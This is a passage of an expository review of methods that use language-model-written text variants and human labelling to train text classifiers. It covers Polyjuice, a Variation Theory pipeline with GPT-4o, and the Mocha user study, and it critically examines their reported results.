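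Differences between the test texts could explain why the two studies disagree. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, trained a small language model on the texts from the four rounds. It scored 0.803 on held-out texts from the same collection and 0.845 on HateCheck. Both test sets consist of texts people wrote to probe classifiers. This was the only case in which a classifier trained on one of the paper's datasets did well on another.

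Large general models now do better on these texts without any training on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.897 on the texts from the four rounds. It scored only 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, where a much smaller model scored 0.801. The datasets define hate differently, so ability alone doesn't explain the lower score, but a high score on texts written to defeat classifiers doesn't reliably predict performance on everyday comments.

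Classifiers that grade short exam answers show a similar limit. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes training one on answers designed to win undeserved marks. The trained classifier handled the kinds of answer it had trained on better than kinds it had not seen. Answers that had often fooled it before training improved it more than answers that had rarely fooled it, which supports Redwood's wish for more blatant failures.

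If a classifier needs to do well on ordinary texts from a new source, labelling texts from that source is more direct than searching for failures. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) adapted hate-speech classifiers trained on one dataset to another, using all six combinations of three datasets. At first, a classifier ranked a hateful post above a harmless one 67% of the time on average. Training on a language model's confident labels for the new posts raised this to 86%, and adding 2,000 human labels raised it to 91% with the best method for each combination. Including the language model's labels in the training mattered more than whether people labelled uncertain posts, posts on which two models disagreed, or random posts.

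## A language model writes the variants and people label them

Writing texts by hand is slow, as the film-review edits and Redwood's search for failures showed. People can label far more texts if software writes them. This approach is called query synthesis, and Lang and Baum's 1992 experiment with handwritten characters made it look hopeless.

Like the halving search for a threshold, the algorithm Baum and Lang used requested labels for points between examples whose labels it already had. It did well on artificial problems, where a program supplied the answers. With people answering, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, a typical question showed a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and the answers were very inconsistent.

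Angluin and colleagues add that psychologists find this normal, because people are generally inconsistent about where a concept ends. Halving therefore leads an algorithm to ask the questions that people answer least reliably. To address this, the researchers let people answer "I don't know" and accepted any classification of those items, reasoning that it doesn't matter how a classifier treats a blur that nobody can identify.

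### Turning points into sentences

Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, were apparently the first to get query synthesis to work for text. They used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that converts a sentence into a list of numbers (here 50) and can turn such a list back into a sentence. Starting from "good movie" and "bad movie", software took the point halfway between them, converted it into a sentence and asked an annotator whether it was favourable. After halving the gap several times, it moved along the boundary between favourable and unfavourable sentences to find more varied points.

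Most of the results were readable, because the network had learned to produce sentences like those in film reviews. For points near the boundary, it wrote phrases such as "nothing spectacular" or "a complete mess", which are not borderline. In one failure, it wrote "the plot is" followed by a placeholder for an unknown word, and the annotator skipped it.

Schumann did all the annotation, labelling 500 sentences for each of six methods without knowing which method had supplied each sentence. Sentences from the better of the two generating methods took a median of 1.4 seconds each to label, compared with 4.1 for randomly chosen ones. At those speeds, 500 sentences would take about 12 minutes instead of 34. For the same number of labels, the generated sentences gave good results at first, but after about 200, real sentences chosen from near the same points did better. For the same annotation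 time, the generated sentences had a clear advantage in F1.

Most of that advantage probably came from the generated sentences being shorter. Their median length was four words, compared with nine for the random sentences, and the time per word differed much less, at roughly 0.35 and 0.46 seconds. Choosing only very short sentences from the pool might have saved nearly as much time, but Schumann and Rehbein didn't test this. Of the generated sentences that received a label, 59% were already in the pool.

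*Polyjuice* (2021) describes a more general tool of the same name, built by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on pairs of similar sentences. The user supplies a sentence and a kind of change, such as negation or deletion, and Polyjuice writes variants. It doesn't aim at a particular label, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, so people still have to label the variants. Labelling them took around 70% less annotation effort than writing variants by hand. This comparison doesn't show whether labelling variants is a better use of time than labelling ordinary texts, a doubt Huang and colleagues raised about hand-written edits.

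### A second model labels most of the variants

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, also reduced the labelling. They used Polyjuice to write variants of sentences from film reviews, and of pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. Copying the original's label to every variant would introduce errors, because some insertions, such as "supposed to be", reverse the correct label. Letting the classifier label the variants would train it on its own mistakes.

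They therefore trained a second model to label variants. It receives the original sentence, the original's label, the variant, and the classifier's predictions for both sentences. This task is easier than the classifier's because the model starts from a correct label and only has to judge whether the change reversed it. They trained the second model on 100 variants labelled by people, used it to label 900 others, and trained the classifier on all 1,000.

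The method chooses informative variants by measuring how much different versions of the labelling model disagree, where each version has random parts of the network switched off. A variant's score is the entropy of the versions' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. If one version gives a variant a 95% chance of being favourable and another gives it 5%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the variant scores 0.71. If both versions give 50%, the score is zero. A human label can settle the disagreement in the first case, but in the second the variant itself may be ambiguous.

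The resulting classifier was about as accurate on new variants as one trained on 1,000 human labels, but needed 90% fewer of them. Its error rate on reviews from other sources also fell, from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp and from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon. When the classifier labelled the variants itself, error rates on both stayed about the same or rose slightly.

But the 100 human labels account for about four fifths of the improvement on new variants. Averaged over eight kinds of change, the error rate was about 19% without any variants, 5% with only the 100 that people had labelled, and 2% with the 900 machine-labelled ones added. Balashankar and colleagues give no such comparison for Yelp or Amazon, where the machine labels may have mattered more.

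They also tested whether the method worked on a kind of change it had not learned from. When they withheld one kind, such as negation, from the labelling model's training but still had it label those variants for the classifier, the classifier's average error stayed at 2%. When they withheld that kind from the classifier as well, its error on those variants rose to about 9%. The labelling model could generalise to new kinds of change, but the classifier still needed examples of each, much as Joshi and He found with hand-written edits.

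Balashankar and colleagues did not examine the quality of the variants, and they warn that the machine labels may drift from those people would give. All the variants in the main test also came from Polyjuice, so a low error rate there doesn't guarantee success on changes a person might make.

### How one review becomes a variant

Choosing which texts to label by the classifier's uncertainty works badly when people have labelled only a handful, because the classifier's probabilities are still unreliable. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tries to overcome this problem, known as a cold start, by having a language model write several variants of each of the first labelled texts.

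Their method takes its name from Variation Theory, an account of human learning by the education researcher Ference Marton. According to the theory, people learn a concept best from examples that differ in only one respect. A child who has seen only green apples can't tell whether "green" refers to the colour or the fruit, but seeing a red apple next to a green one makes it clear. Minimal pairs apply the same idea to a classifier.

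One of the paper's examples is a restaurant review about a bill of around $400. The reviewer was upset that the staff were "stingy about a $8 piece of cake". The review is labelled "price", and the aim is to turn it into one labelled "service".

Software first learns pattern rules from the labelled reviews. A rule can refer to a word in any form, a word and its synonyms, a part of speech, or a type of thing such as a place or a sum of money. PaTAT, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, finds up to five rules that together match the reviews with a given label and exclude the others. The rule for this review matches any sum of money or any synonym of "price".

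GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then lists phrases that fit the rule but could appear in a text about service. One for this rule would be "a $50 tip". In a second request, GPT-4o rewrites the review using one of its phrases. It must stay close to the original, make the review no longer about price, and avoid the word "service". It can also reply that no such sentence is possible. In the paper's example, GPT-4o keeps both sums of money but writes that "the service was upsetting", which breaks the instruction to avoid that word.

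Each variant then has to pass three filters:

1. A set of text-matching rules removes unfinished sentences, formatting errors and repetitions of the instructions.
2. PaTAT's rule has to match the variant, as it matched the original.
3. GPT-4o has to judge that the variant has gained the new label and lost the old one.

Crowd workers editing the film reviews changed the words that justified the label, but the second filter requires these variants to keep the words that match the rule or replace them with others that also match. This makes sense when the rule is too broad. From "The food was amazing" and "Good food with great variety", both labelled "products", PaTAT learns two rules. One matches "food" followed later by an adjective, and the other matches "amazing" or a synonym. The second rule would also match praise for the waiters. A variant about amazing waiters, labelled "service", teaches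 the classifier that "amazing" is not evidence of "products", just as Jigsaw's harmless passages taught its classifier that "gay" is not evidence of toxicity.

### The simulation

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested the pipeline on 495 Yelp reviews in four categories, 540 requests to a virtual assistant in 18 categories, and 500 tweets expressing six emotions. No annotators took part. The labels for the original texts came from the datasets, and GPT-4o labelled the variants. The table shows BERT's F1 after 10 and 150 labels, averaged over categories and eight runs. ALPS is an existing method of choosing texts to label, designed for cold starts.

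| Training texts | Yelp, 10 | Yelp, 150 | Requests, 10 | Requests, 150 | Emotions, 10 | Emotions, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| ALPS | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Variants without pattern rules | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Variants with pattern rules | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

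With ten labels, the full pipeline scores highest on all three datasets, and on Yelp it scores more than twice as high as random choice. The lead on Yelp shrinks to 0.53 against 0.51 at 170 labels. On emotions, uncertainty sampling is well ahead by 100 labels. On requests, both kinds of variant stay far ahead of random choice, but from 70 labels the variants written without pattern rules do better than those written with them.

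Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that later variants repeat patterns the classifier has already learned, and that the classifier may overfit to the style of synthetic text. They recommend switching back to real texts at some point. Hand-written edits also lost their advantage as the training set grew, though not until it reached about 2,000 examples.

They also used GPT-4o as the classifier, with the labelled texts as examples in its prompt. With variants, its F1 on Yelp rose from 0.55 at 10 labels to 0.69 at 50, compared with a rise from 0.38 to 0.61 with randomly chosen examples. At 70 labels, F1 was lower with variants than with random choice (0.59 against 0.65). It was higher with variants at 120 labels (0.78 against 0.74), but scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, so this difference may be due to chance.

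The GPT-4o results have a further problem. In an earlier version of the paper, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) give the same scores for random choice, to two decimal places on all three datasets, but attribute them to GPT-3.5, an older model. On requests, the score with variants at 90 labels rose from 0.40 in the earlier version to 0.66 in the published one, while the score for random choice stayed at 0.57. Either one version has the wrong model name, or the published paper compares GPT-4o with variants to GPT-3.5 without them. The BERT scores are the same in both versions and are safer to rely on, although the versions differ on which model wrote the variants.

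### Extra texts and missing categories

Part of the early gain on requests comes from having examples of more categories. If an annotator labels ten random requests from 18 equally common categories, about eight categories will have an example and ten will have none. A classifier that never assigns a category scores zero on it, so even perfect results on the other eight would give an average F1 of only about 0.44. The pipeline tries to write a variant for every other label, which supplies examples for the missing categories. Asking a language model for a few examples of each missing category might do the same without any pattern rules.

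The pipeline also trains BERT on more texts. Gebreegziabher and colleagues count only the original texts as labels, which is reasonable if GPT-4o's checks cost almost nothing and are reliable. In a project where people check every variant, they should count too. Suppose each original has one variant for every other category and people label them all. Ten originals then require the following numbers of labels:

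| Dataset | Labels needed | F1 with variants | F1 with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 40 | 0.38 | 0.33 at 50 labels |
| Requests | 180 | 0.33 | 0.25 at 170 labels |
| Emotions | 60 | 0.27 | 0.31 at 50 labels |

On this rough count, variants still do better on Yelp and requests, though by a smaller margin, and random choice does better on emotions. The lead on Yelp would also disappear sooner. Fifty originals and their variants would need 200 labels and give 0.47, whereas random choice reaches 0.51 with 170.

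Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because removing variants improved the results. The next table shows BERT's F1 on Yelp with different filters:

| Filters applied to the variants | 10 labels | 70 labels | 120 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Format | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Format and pattern rule | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Format and GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

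Random choice without variants scored 0.16, 0.35 and 0.45, so unfiltered variants were worse than none. GPT-4o's check made the largest difference from 70 labels on. The pattern rule helped a lot at ten labels, but only when combined with GPT-4o's check, and by 120 labels it added almost nothing. The "variants without pattern rules" in the main experiment seem to have been unfiltered too. If so, their low early scores on Yelp don't isolate the effect of Variation Theory, and the last two rows of this table are the better comparison.

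The simulation did not test having GPT-4o label real reviews from the pool. That would also require no human time, and the texts would resemble the ones the classifier has to handle. Hakimi and colleagues got good results from this kind of labelling with TikTok comments. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of BERT's gain comes from well-designed variants and how much from GPT-4o's knowledge of the categories.

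The method also works when Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, writes the variants instead of GPT-4o. With Llama's variants, BERT scored 0.31 on Yelp with ten labels and 0.64 with 120. The 0.64 is well above the main pipeline's 0.50, which makes it less likely that variants in general stop helping after 70 labels.

### Variants that belong in two categories

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also report how often GPT-4o thought a variant had gained the new label, and how often it thought the variant had lost the old one:

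| | Yelp | Requests | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pattern rule | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Has the new label | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Has lost the old label | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The paper's formulas give each variant a single label, so a variant that gains the new label, such as "price", must have lost the old one, such as "service". The values in the third row should therefore be at least as high as those in the second, but they are lower on all three datasets.

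The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o could assign more than one label. On Yelp, 98% of the variants had the new label and 55% still had the old one. These add up to 153%, so at least 53% of the variants must have had both. The same calculation gives at least 15% for requests and 28% for emotions. An error in the formulas or figures could also explain the mismatch, but the paper contains other evidence of double labels. Among the variants that had passed only the first two filters, the researchers found some that were the original sentence with a few words about the new topic added.

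The rewritten review about the $400 bill has the same problem. It is meant to be a complaint about the service, but most readers would say it is still a complaint about the price. The pipeline's design makes this likely, because each rewrite has to keep the words that match the rule for "price" while removing the label "price". That is easy if the rule is accidental, like the one for "amazing", but the two requirements conflict if the rule captures what the label means, as a rule about sums of money largely does for "price".

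If the third filter works as described, it removes variants with two labels before training. The reported rates must describe the variants before that filter, since both rates would be 1 afterwards. On Yelp, the filter would have discarded more than half of the variants, which is a small loss when a model writes them. But any that get through harm the classifier by teaching it, for example, that a review about a $400 bill isn't about price.

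People would have the same difficulty if they had to choose one label for each variant. A review about both price and service is readable, unlike a blurred digit between a 5 and a 7, but it also has no single right label, so two careful annotators could choose differently. Letting them select both labels or reject the variant would avoid recording an arbitrary choice as a correction.

Leaving these decisions to GPT-4o may reduce a person's control over what the classifier learns. With three variants for each Yelp review, three quarters of the training texts would have labels from GPT-4o. This may do little harm when everyone agrees on what counts as "price". But if someone wants to count stinginess over a slice of cake as bad service, regardless of the cake's price, the classifier would still learn mostly from GPT-4o's definition. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may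 introduce biases. They left the question of how people label the variants to later work, in which annotators used a system called Mocha.

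## Mocha: labelling variants with the changes highlighted

In the simulation by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the variants and decided their labels, but in a tool called Mocha, a person does the labelling. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and a study of it with 18 people. The variants come from much the same pipeline, which is designed to change a text's label while keeping the words that match a pattern rule. Mocha adds a screen that shows the rules and highlights the new words in each variant. It also allows several labels per text, so a person can label a review as both "price" and "service".

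### A session with the tool

The paper follows an imaginary user, Alice, who wants to sort snippets of online reviews. She has a list of labels but hasn't decided, for instance, whether friendly staff count as "service" or "environment". After every ten labels, Mocha lists the rules it has learned and suggests labels for other texts that match them. Alice can click on a rule to see the texts that match it and check whether the rule is too broad.

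Suppose she labels "Breakfast was delicious" as "products", and the rule for that label matches "delicious", "good" or a synonym of either. GPT-4o lists phrases that should fit the rule but concern price. One of the paper's examples is "good but overpriced", which would give the variant "Breakfast was good but overpriced". Mocha shows it below the original, with "price" as the suggested label:

| Words in the variant | Display | Reason |
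|---|---|---|
| "Breakfast was" | Grey | They are also in the original |
| "but overpriced" | Black | They are new |
| "good" | Colour of the "products" label | It matches the rule for "products" |

The coloured word would make the classifier label this sentence "products". That label would be half right, since the reviewer liked the food, and Alice would probably choose both labels. A variant such as "Breakfast was a good deal" does more to correct the rule. If she labels it "price" alone, "good" occurs in a text that isn't about products, and in the next round of training the software looks for a rule that doesn't match this text.

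To decide which words to turn grey, Mocha looks for the smallest number of deletions and insertions of whole words that turns the original into the variant:

**edits = words in the original + words in the variant − 2 × words kept in the same order**

Changing "Breakfast was delicious" to "Breakfast was pretty cheap" means deleting "delicious" and inserting "pretty" and "cheap". The sentences have three and four words and share two, so the number of edits is 3 + 4 − (2 × 2) = 3. Mocha also keeps as long an unbroken phrase as possible unchanged, so that the grey and black words don't alternate too much.

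### The theory behind the colours

The display is based on Structural Alignment Theory, which says that people compare two things by matching the parts that play the same role, and then noticing how the matched parts differ. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, illustrate this with two pictures. In one, a robot repairs a car, and in the other, a man repairs a robot. Someone who compares the pictures by what is happening will match the first robot with the man, because both are doing the repairing, even though the second picture also contains a robot.

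Differences between matched parts of two things are called alignable. Police cars take suspects to a police station, for example, while ambulances take injured people to a hospital. A difference is nonalignable if one thing has a feature with no counterpart in the other, such as the weapons that police cars usually carry and ambulances don't. Markman and Gentner gave 32 students up to a minute to list the similarities or the differences between two words. For similar pairs, students listed an average of 4.14 alignable differences and 0.62 nonalignable ones. For dissimilar pairs, the averages were 3.32 and 2.07. Students therefore thought of alignable differences more easily, especially when the two things had a lot in common, as a text and its variant do.

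Gentner and Gunn (1998), in *Structural Alignment Facilitates Discovering Differences*, tested whether comparing two things makes their differences easier to find. Some participants first named a similarity between the two words in each pair. Under time pressure, they then named a difference for an average of 8.5 of these pairs and 7.1 new ones. Other participants first thought of a connection between the words, such as a child climbing a tree. They did no better on the pairs they had seen (6.1) than on new ones (7.2).

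Those participants found the similarities themselves, whereas Mocha finds them for its users. *MOCHA* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and Li, 2024), a short description of an earlier version, presents this as an advantage because users can skip that step and go straight to asking whether the change affects the label. The theory supports the idea that people will notice the change, but it doesn't imply that they can label a text correctly without reading the part that stayed the same.

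Mocha also matches words rather than the roles that the theory is about. "My sister was overcharged by the manager" means the same as "The manager overcharged my sister", but only two of the first sentence's seven words would turn grey. The comparison works best when GPT-4o follows its instructions to replace a phrase and leave the rest of the sentence alone.

Some distinctions are hard to teach with close pairs. Gentner points out that the members of many categories overlap somewhat with those of neighbouring categories but differ from them in many ways. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept a related criticism, that nonalignable differences can matter too. For example, comparing a plane's engine with a car's shows a difference in size, but the plane's wings and the car's wheels are more informative about which one flies.

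### Eighteen people, three conditions

Each participant used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each, in varying order:

| Variants | Changes highlighted | Items labelled, average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Written without pattern rules | No | 70.8 (31.2) |
| Written with pattern rules | No | 69.7 (31.0) |
| Written with pattern rules | Yes | 84.6 (26.0) |

Nine participants labelled Yelp reviews by topic, and nine labelled passages from tales by emotion (fearful, sad, happy, surprised, or angry and disgusted). All were between 18 and 34 and had a university degree, and all but one had some experience of machine learning. The researchers told them to follow their own interpretation of the labels and to think aloud as they worked.

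With highlighting, participants labelled about 20% more items. They took about as long to label the first variant in a batch as they did without it, but finished the whole batch significantly faster. The second and third versions used the same kind of variants, so the gain must come from the highlighting. Practice is unlikely to explain it, because the highlighted version came first for six participants, second for seven and last for five.

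The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers compared batch times with a test that assumes independent observations. If they entered each batch separately, the data included repeated measurements from the same person, which violates that assumption and makes the reported p-value (below 0.0001) too small. They report no test for the number of items. Thinking aloud may also have exaggerated the saving, since leaving out a phrase saves more time when reading aloud than when reading silently.

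Participants rated the highlighted version higher for usefulness, for what they learned about the data and for their control over the model. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and their answers to NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, did not differ significantly between versions. The 2024 description presented reduced cognitive load as a fact in its summary but only as an expectation in its text. The study found no evidence of a reduction, though with 18 participants it could have missed a small one.

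Pattern rules alone made no measurable difference to speed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues argue that the rules were still essential, because variants written with them share the structure that makes highlighting possible. The study didn't test this, because none of its versions highlighted changes in variants written without rules. Those variants are presumably also edits of an original, so the same word comparison would work on them and might have saved just as much time.

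### What happened to the classifiers

For each participant, the researchers trained one classifier on the real texts that person had labelled and another on the real texts plus the labelled variants. The averages below are calculated from the 18 individual results:

| | Without variants | With variants |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.64 |

F1 rose for 16 of the 18 participants. For participant 17 it was essentially unchanged, falling from 0.68 to 0.67 with the same precision and recall. Participant 18 had by far the best classifier without variants, and adding them lowered its F1 from 0.92 to 0.78, mostly because recall fell from 0.90 to 0.67.

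Participant 10, who was labelling emotions, had the largest gain, from 0.45 to 0.85. Early on, this participant noticed that the classifier's rule for "fearful" matched the word "sister" and its synonyms. The classifier was giving correct labels for the wrong reason, presumably because a few frightening passages happened to mention a sister. Participant 10 then concentrated on variants that mentioned a sister but expressed another emotion. With these labels in the training data, the word no longer separated fearful passages from the rest, and the software replaced the rule with two others, one matching "frighten" or "stand" and the other matching "small".

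This is the same kind of error as Jigsaw's with the word "gay", but here the person could read the faulty rule and choose examples to correct it. The new rules were closer to what participant 10 had in mind, but the repair was incomplete. "Frighten" belongs in a rule about fear, but "stand" and "small" look nearly as accidental as "sister". More labelling might have removed them too.

Other participants saw similar changes. One rule for "sad" matched any mention of a person, and a later rule required a synonym of "weep" followed by a noun. For participant 4, the classifier had too few examples to learn any rule for "service" until it received labelled variants.

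### Why the rise in F1 is hard to interpret

The classifiers trained with variants also had more training data. If a participant labels 20 real texts and 60 variants, one classifier learns from 20 examples and the other from 80. Extra data of any kind can produce a gain of this size. In the earlier simulation, BERT's F1 on Yelp reviews rose from 0.26 to 0.45 when the number of randomly chosen real texts went from 30 to 90. That rise of 0.19 is close to the average of 0.20 in Mocha's study, but BERT is a different kind of classifier, so the match is only suggestive. A fairer comparison would have participants spend the same 25 minutes labelling only real texts.

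The results also don't separate variants written with pattern rules from those written without them. Every participant labelled both kinds, but the paper reports a single pair of classifiers per person. The rise in F1 is therefore at most evidence for labelled variants in general, not for Variation Theory in particular.

It is also unclear which texts the researchers tested the classifiers on. They treated each participant's final labels as the ground truth, and describe the participant's dataset as including the variants. If the test data included them, the classifier trained without variants was at a disadvantage, because the pipeline generates variants that are meant to match a rule but belong under a different label. Suppose a rule for "products" matches ten real texts and nine of them are about products, so its precision is 0.90. If the test data also includes ten variants that match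 the rule, and only five are about products, the same rule's precision drops to 14/20, or 0.70. A classifier trained on those variants would avoid most of these errors, partly because its training data included their correct labels.

The agreement scores raise a similar question. Participants agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.67 on Yelp and 0.41 on emotions, calculated with a version of kappa for more than two people. Each participant agreed more with their own classifier, at 0.76 and 0.87. Agreement this high would favour personal classifiers, since no single classifier could have matched nine people who disagreed so much about emotions. However, the 0.87 on emotions is inconsistent with the average F1 of 0.71, because kappa for a single label can never be higher than F1. The researchers must have calculated the two scores on different texts or averaged them differently.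 If they calculated kappa on texts the classifier had trained on, it would be weak evidence of how well the classifier labels new ones.

### Definitions that change during labelling

Labelling variants also changed some participants' minds about the labels. After labelling the variants of one sentence, participant 4 went back to the original, which was labelled "service", and added "products", reasoning that a business such as a doctor's office sells a service as its product. Participant 3 noticed a part of the sentence that had seemed unimportant before and decided that "service" should cover comments about staff. Participant 16 adopted a looser definition of "happy" that didn't depend on the word itself.

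*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) had already introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category during labelling, which can make the labels inconsistent. Its remedy, structured labelling, lets people group items as they label. In five experiments, this made labels more consistent than ordinary labelling did. Amershi (2016) explained in a talk that the groups help people see and remember their earlier decisions.

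Similar problems arise when several people share the work. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes how crowd workers with incomplete guidelines interpret a category differently and give conflicting labels. Screening out poor workers doesn't help, since the workers who disagree may have done nothing wrong. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (Felix and Dasgupta) deals with an even more open task, in which analysts sort documents before they know what the labels will be.

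If a definition can change, a correct label may be one that matches what the person thought at the time, what they think at the end, or what a written definition requires. The Mocha study used final labels as the ground truth, which amounts to the second choice. This makes sense for a personal classifier, but only if people go back and update their earlier labels. Suppose someone labels 80 texts and broadens the definition of "service" halfway through. Ten of the first 40 texts should now have a different label, but the person corrects only three of them. A classifier that had learned the new definition perfectly would disagree with the remaining seven labels and score 91%, while one that reproduced the person's inconsistency would score 100%.

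Participant 4 did go back, but only to the text whose variants were on the screen. The paper describes no feature for finding every earlier label that a new definition affects. One way to measure the problem is to have people label some texts twice and check whether their two labels match. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, called intra-annotator agreement, to study why labels vary. With Mocha, a low score would still need interpreting, because someone who has thought harder about a category should label some texts differently the second time.

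A written definition makes it easier to tell a change of mind from a mistake. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026), three language models labelled the same texts under different definitions of a concept. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models included it under one definition and excluded it under another that requires at least 50 protesters, and both labels are correct under their own definitions. Other disagreements were errors. Any text that meets a definition of assassination limited to successful attacks must also meet the same definition without that limit. Yet under the wider definition, the models left out 4.5–9.6% of the texts they included under the narrower one.

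Mocha's participants wrote no definitions, so their labels allow no such check. Agile Deliberation, Google's system for refining categories with borderline images, keeps a written definition. When a person's label differs from the classifier's, the person adds a short reason, such as that a salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be acceptable. The system then drafts several new definitions and picks the one whose classifier best matches the labels so far. Old labels can still skew this choice, but the person can read the definition and edit it. A participant in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), which describes a tool for developing written instructions and test examples together, reported that collecting ambiguous cases had led to more detailed criteria.

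### When the model leads the person

Participants also relied on the label they had given the original text when they labelled its variants. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the original an anchor for these later decisions. Relying on the earlier label may be sensible when a variant differs by only a few words, but it means the labels in a batch are not independent judgements.

Participant 18 seems to have taken a label from the classifier's rule. GPT-4o had suggested "sad" for a variant, but the participant saw that the text also matched the classifier's rule for "fearful" and chose both labels, saying that without this context the choice would "probably" have been "only sad". The researchers treat this as an example of useful context. But the colour is meant to mark words that may be misleading the classifier, and here the participant took a match as a reason to agree with it. The new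 label then reinforced the classifier's rule. Participant 18's classifier was also the one that variants made clearly worse, though a single remark doesn't establish a connection.

Some participants may also have drawn the wrong conclusions about the classifier. Participants 3 and 5 thought that if a variant still fitted its original label, the classifier probably hadn't learned that label properly. But such a variant may be a sign of a good rule, because the old label is hardest to remove when the rule captures what that label means, as with the $400 bill. It may also just be a poor rewrite by GPT-4o. Participants said Mocha helped them understand the model, but nobody tested whether their understanding was right.

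### What the grey words can hide

While thinking aloud, participants generally skipped the grey words and read out the black ones. Some may have read the grey words silently. But if they didn't, they saved some of the time by not reading the whole text, and the study has no independent measure of how accurate their labels were.

In an invented example of how this could go wrong, a user labels the review "The waiter forgot our drinks twice, but the soup was delicious" as "products" and overlooks the complaint about service. GPT-4o writes a variant about price, "The waiter forgot our drinks twice, but the soup was a good deal", and one about the environment, "The waiter forgot our drinks twice, but the view was good". The only new words are "a good deal" in the first variant and "view" and "good" in the second. A user who reads just those words will accept the suggested labels, "price" and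 "environment", and miss the service complaint both times.

Because of one oversight, three texts about a forgetful waiter are missing the label "service". The classifier treats them as evidence against any rule that connects waiters with service. If the user had correctly labelled the original with both "products" and "service", "service" would probably have carried over to the variants. Skimming the grey words is therefore fairly safe if the first label is complete, but if it is incomplete, the user repeats the omission in the variants.

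Grey words can also reverse the meaning of black ones. Suppose a user labels "The prince was no longer afraid" as "happy", and GPT-4o changes it to "The prince was no longer happy" and suggests the label "sad". Only "happy" is black, so a reader who skims may wrongly reject the suggestion. Deletions could be even harder to spot. If GPT-4o shortens "The waiter was not rude" to "The waiter was rude", every remaining word also occurs in the original. The paper describes colours only for words in the variant, so the whole sentence would appear in grey.

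How often this happens is unknown, but we can estimate how much lost accuracy the extra speed could make up for. The rough count used for the crowd labels assumes that each wrong label cancels a correct one. On that count, 70 labels at 90% accuracy leave a surplus of 56 correct ones, and 84.6 labels would leave the same surplus at about 83% accuracy. Highlighting would therefore still be worthwhile if it caused a few extra errors scattered at random. Errors that repeat across a batch, like the missing "service" labels, would do more damage than this calculation suggests, because they all push the classifier in the same direction.

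Researchers could test this with existing technology by including some variants whose grey words determine the label, then comparing the labels people give with and without highlighting. No such follow-up to the Mocha study seems to have appeared by December 2026. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested only rule-based classifiers, and they call for longer studies and for tests of other kinds of classifier and text.

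*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. A teacher looks at an image and an altered version side by side and decides whether the alteration is valid. The teacher can be a person, but the paper notes that this becomes impractical when an experiment needs feedback on thousands of images, so it also allows artificial teachers, such as a second model trained on data without the false cue. Artificial teachers make experiments easier to repeat, but those experiments can't show what a human teacher would overlook.

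## What happens when the highlighted words are the wrong ones

Nobody has measured how often Mocha's grey and black text makes people miss something important, but an older experiment measured the effect of misleading cues using ordinary highlighting. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers texts to classify and deliberately highlighted unhelpful passages in some of them.

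Each text came with one of three questions. For research paper abstracts, the question was either whether the study involved people aged 60 or over (135 papers) or whether it involved technology for socialising online (150 papers). For Amazon reviews, the question was whether the review was about a book (400 reviews).

### How the team graded the highlights

The team first asked workers to classify the texts and mark the passages that supported their answers. This produced 2,722 highlights, between three and seven for each text. Two researchers then graded them:

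- **Good:** the passage contains enough information for the right decision.
- **Suboptimal:** it could help, but other passages would be more suitable.
- **Neutral:** it contains no information that bears on the decision.
- **Bad:** it could lead a worker to the wrong decision.

Suppose a paper about back pain mentions that the researchers recruited patients through Facebook. For the question about social technology, highlighting "recruited through Facebook" would be bad because it suggests the answer is yes, while highlighting "the results were significant" would be neutral.

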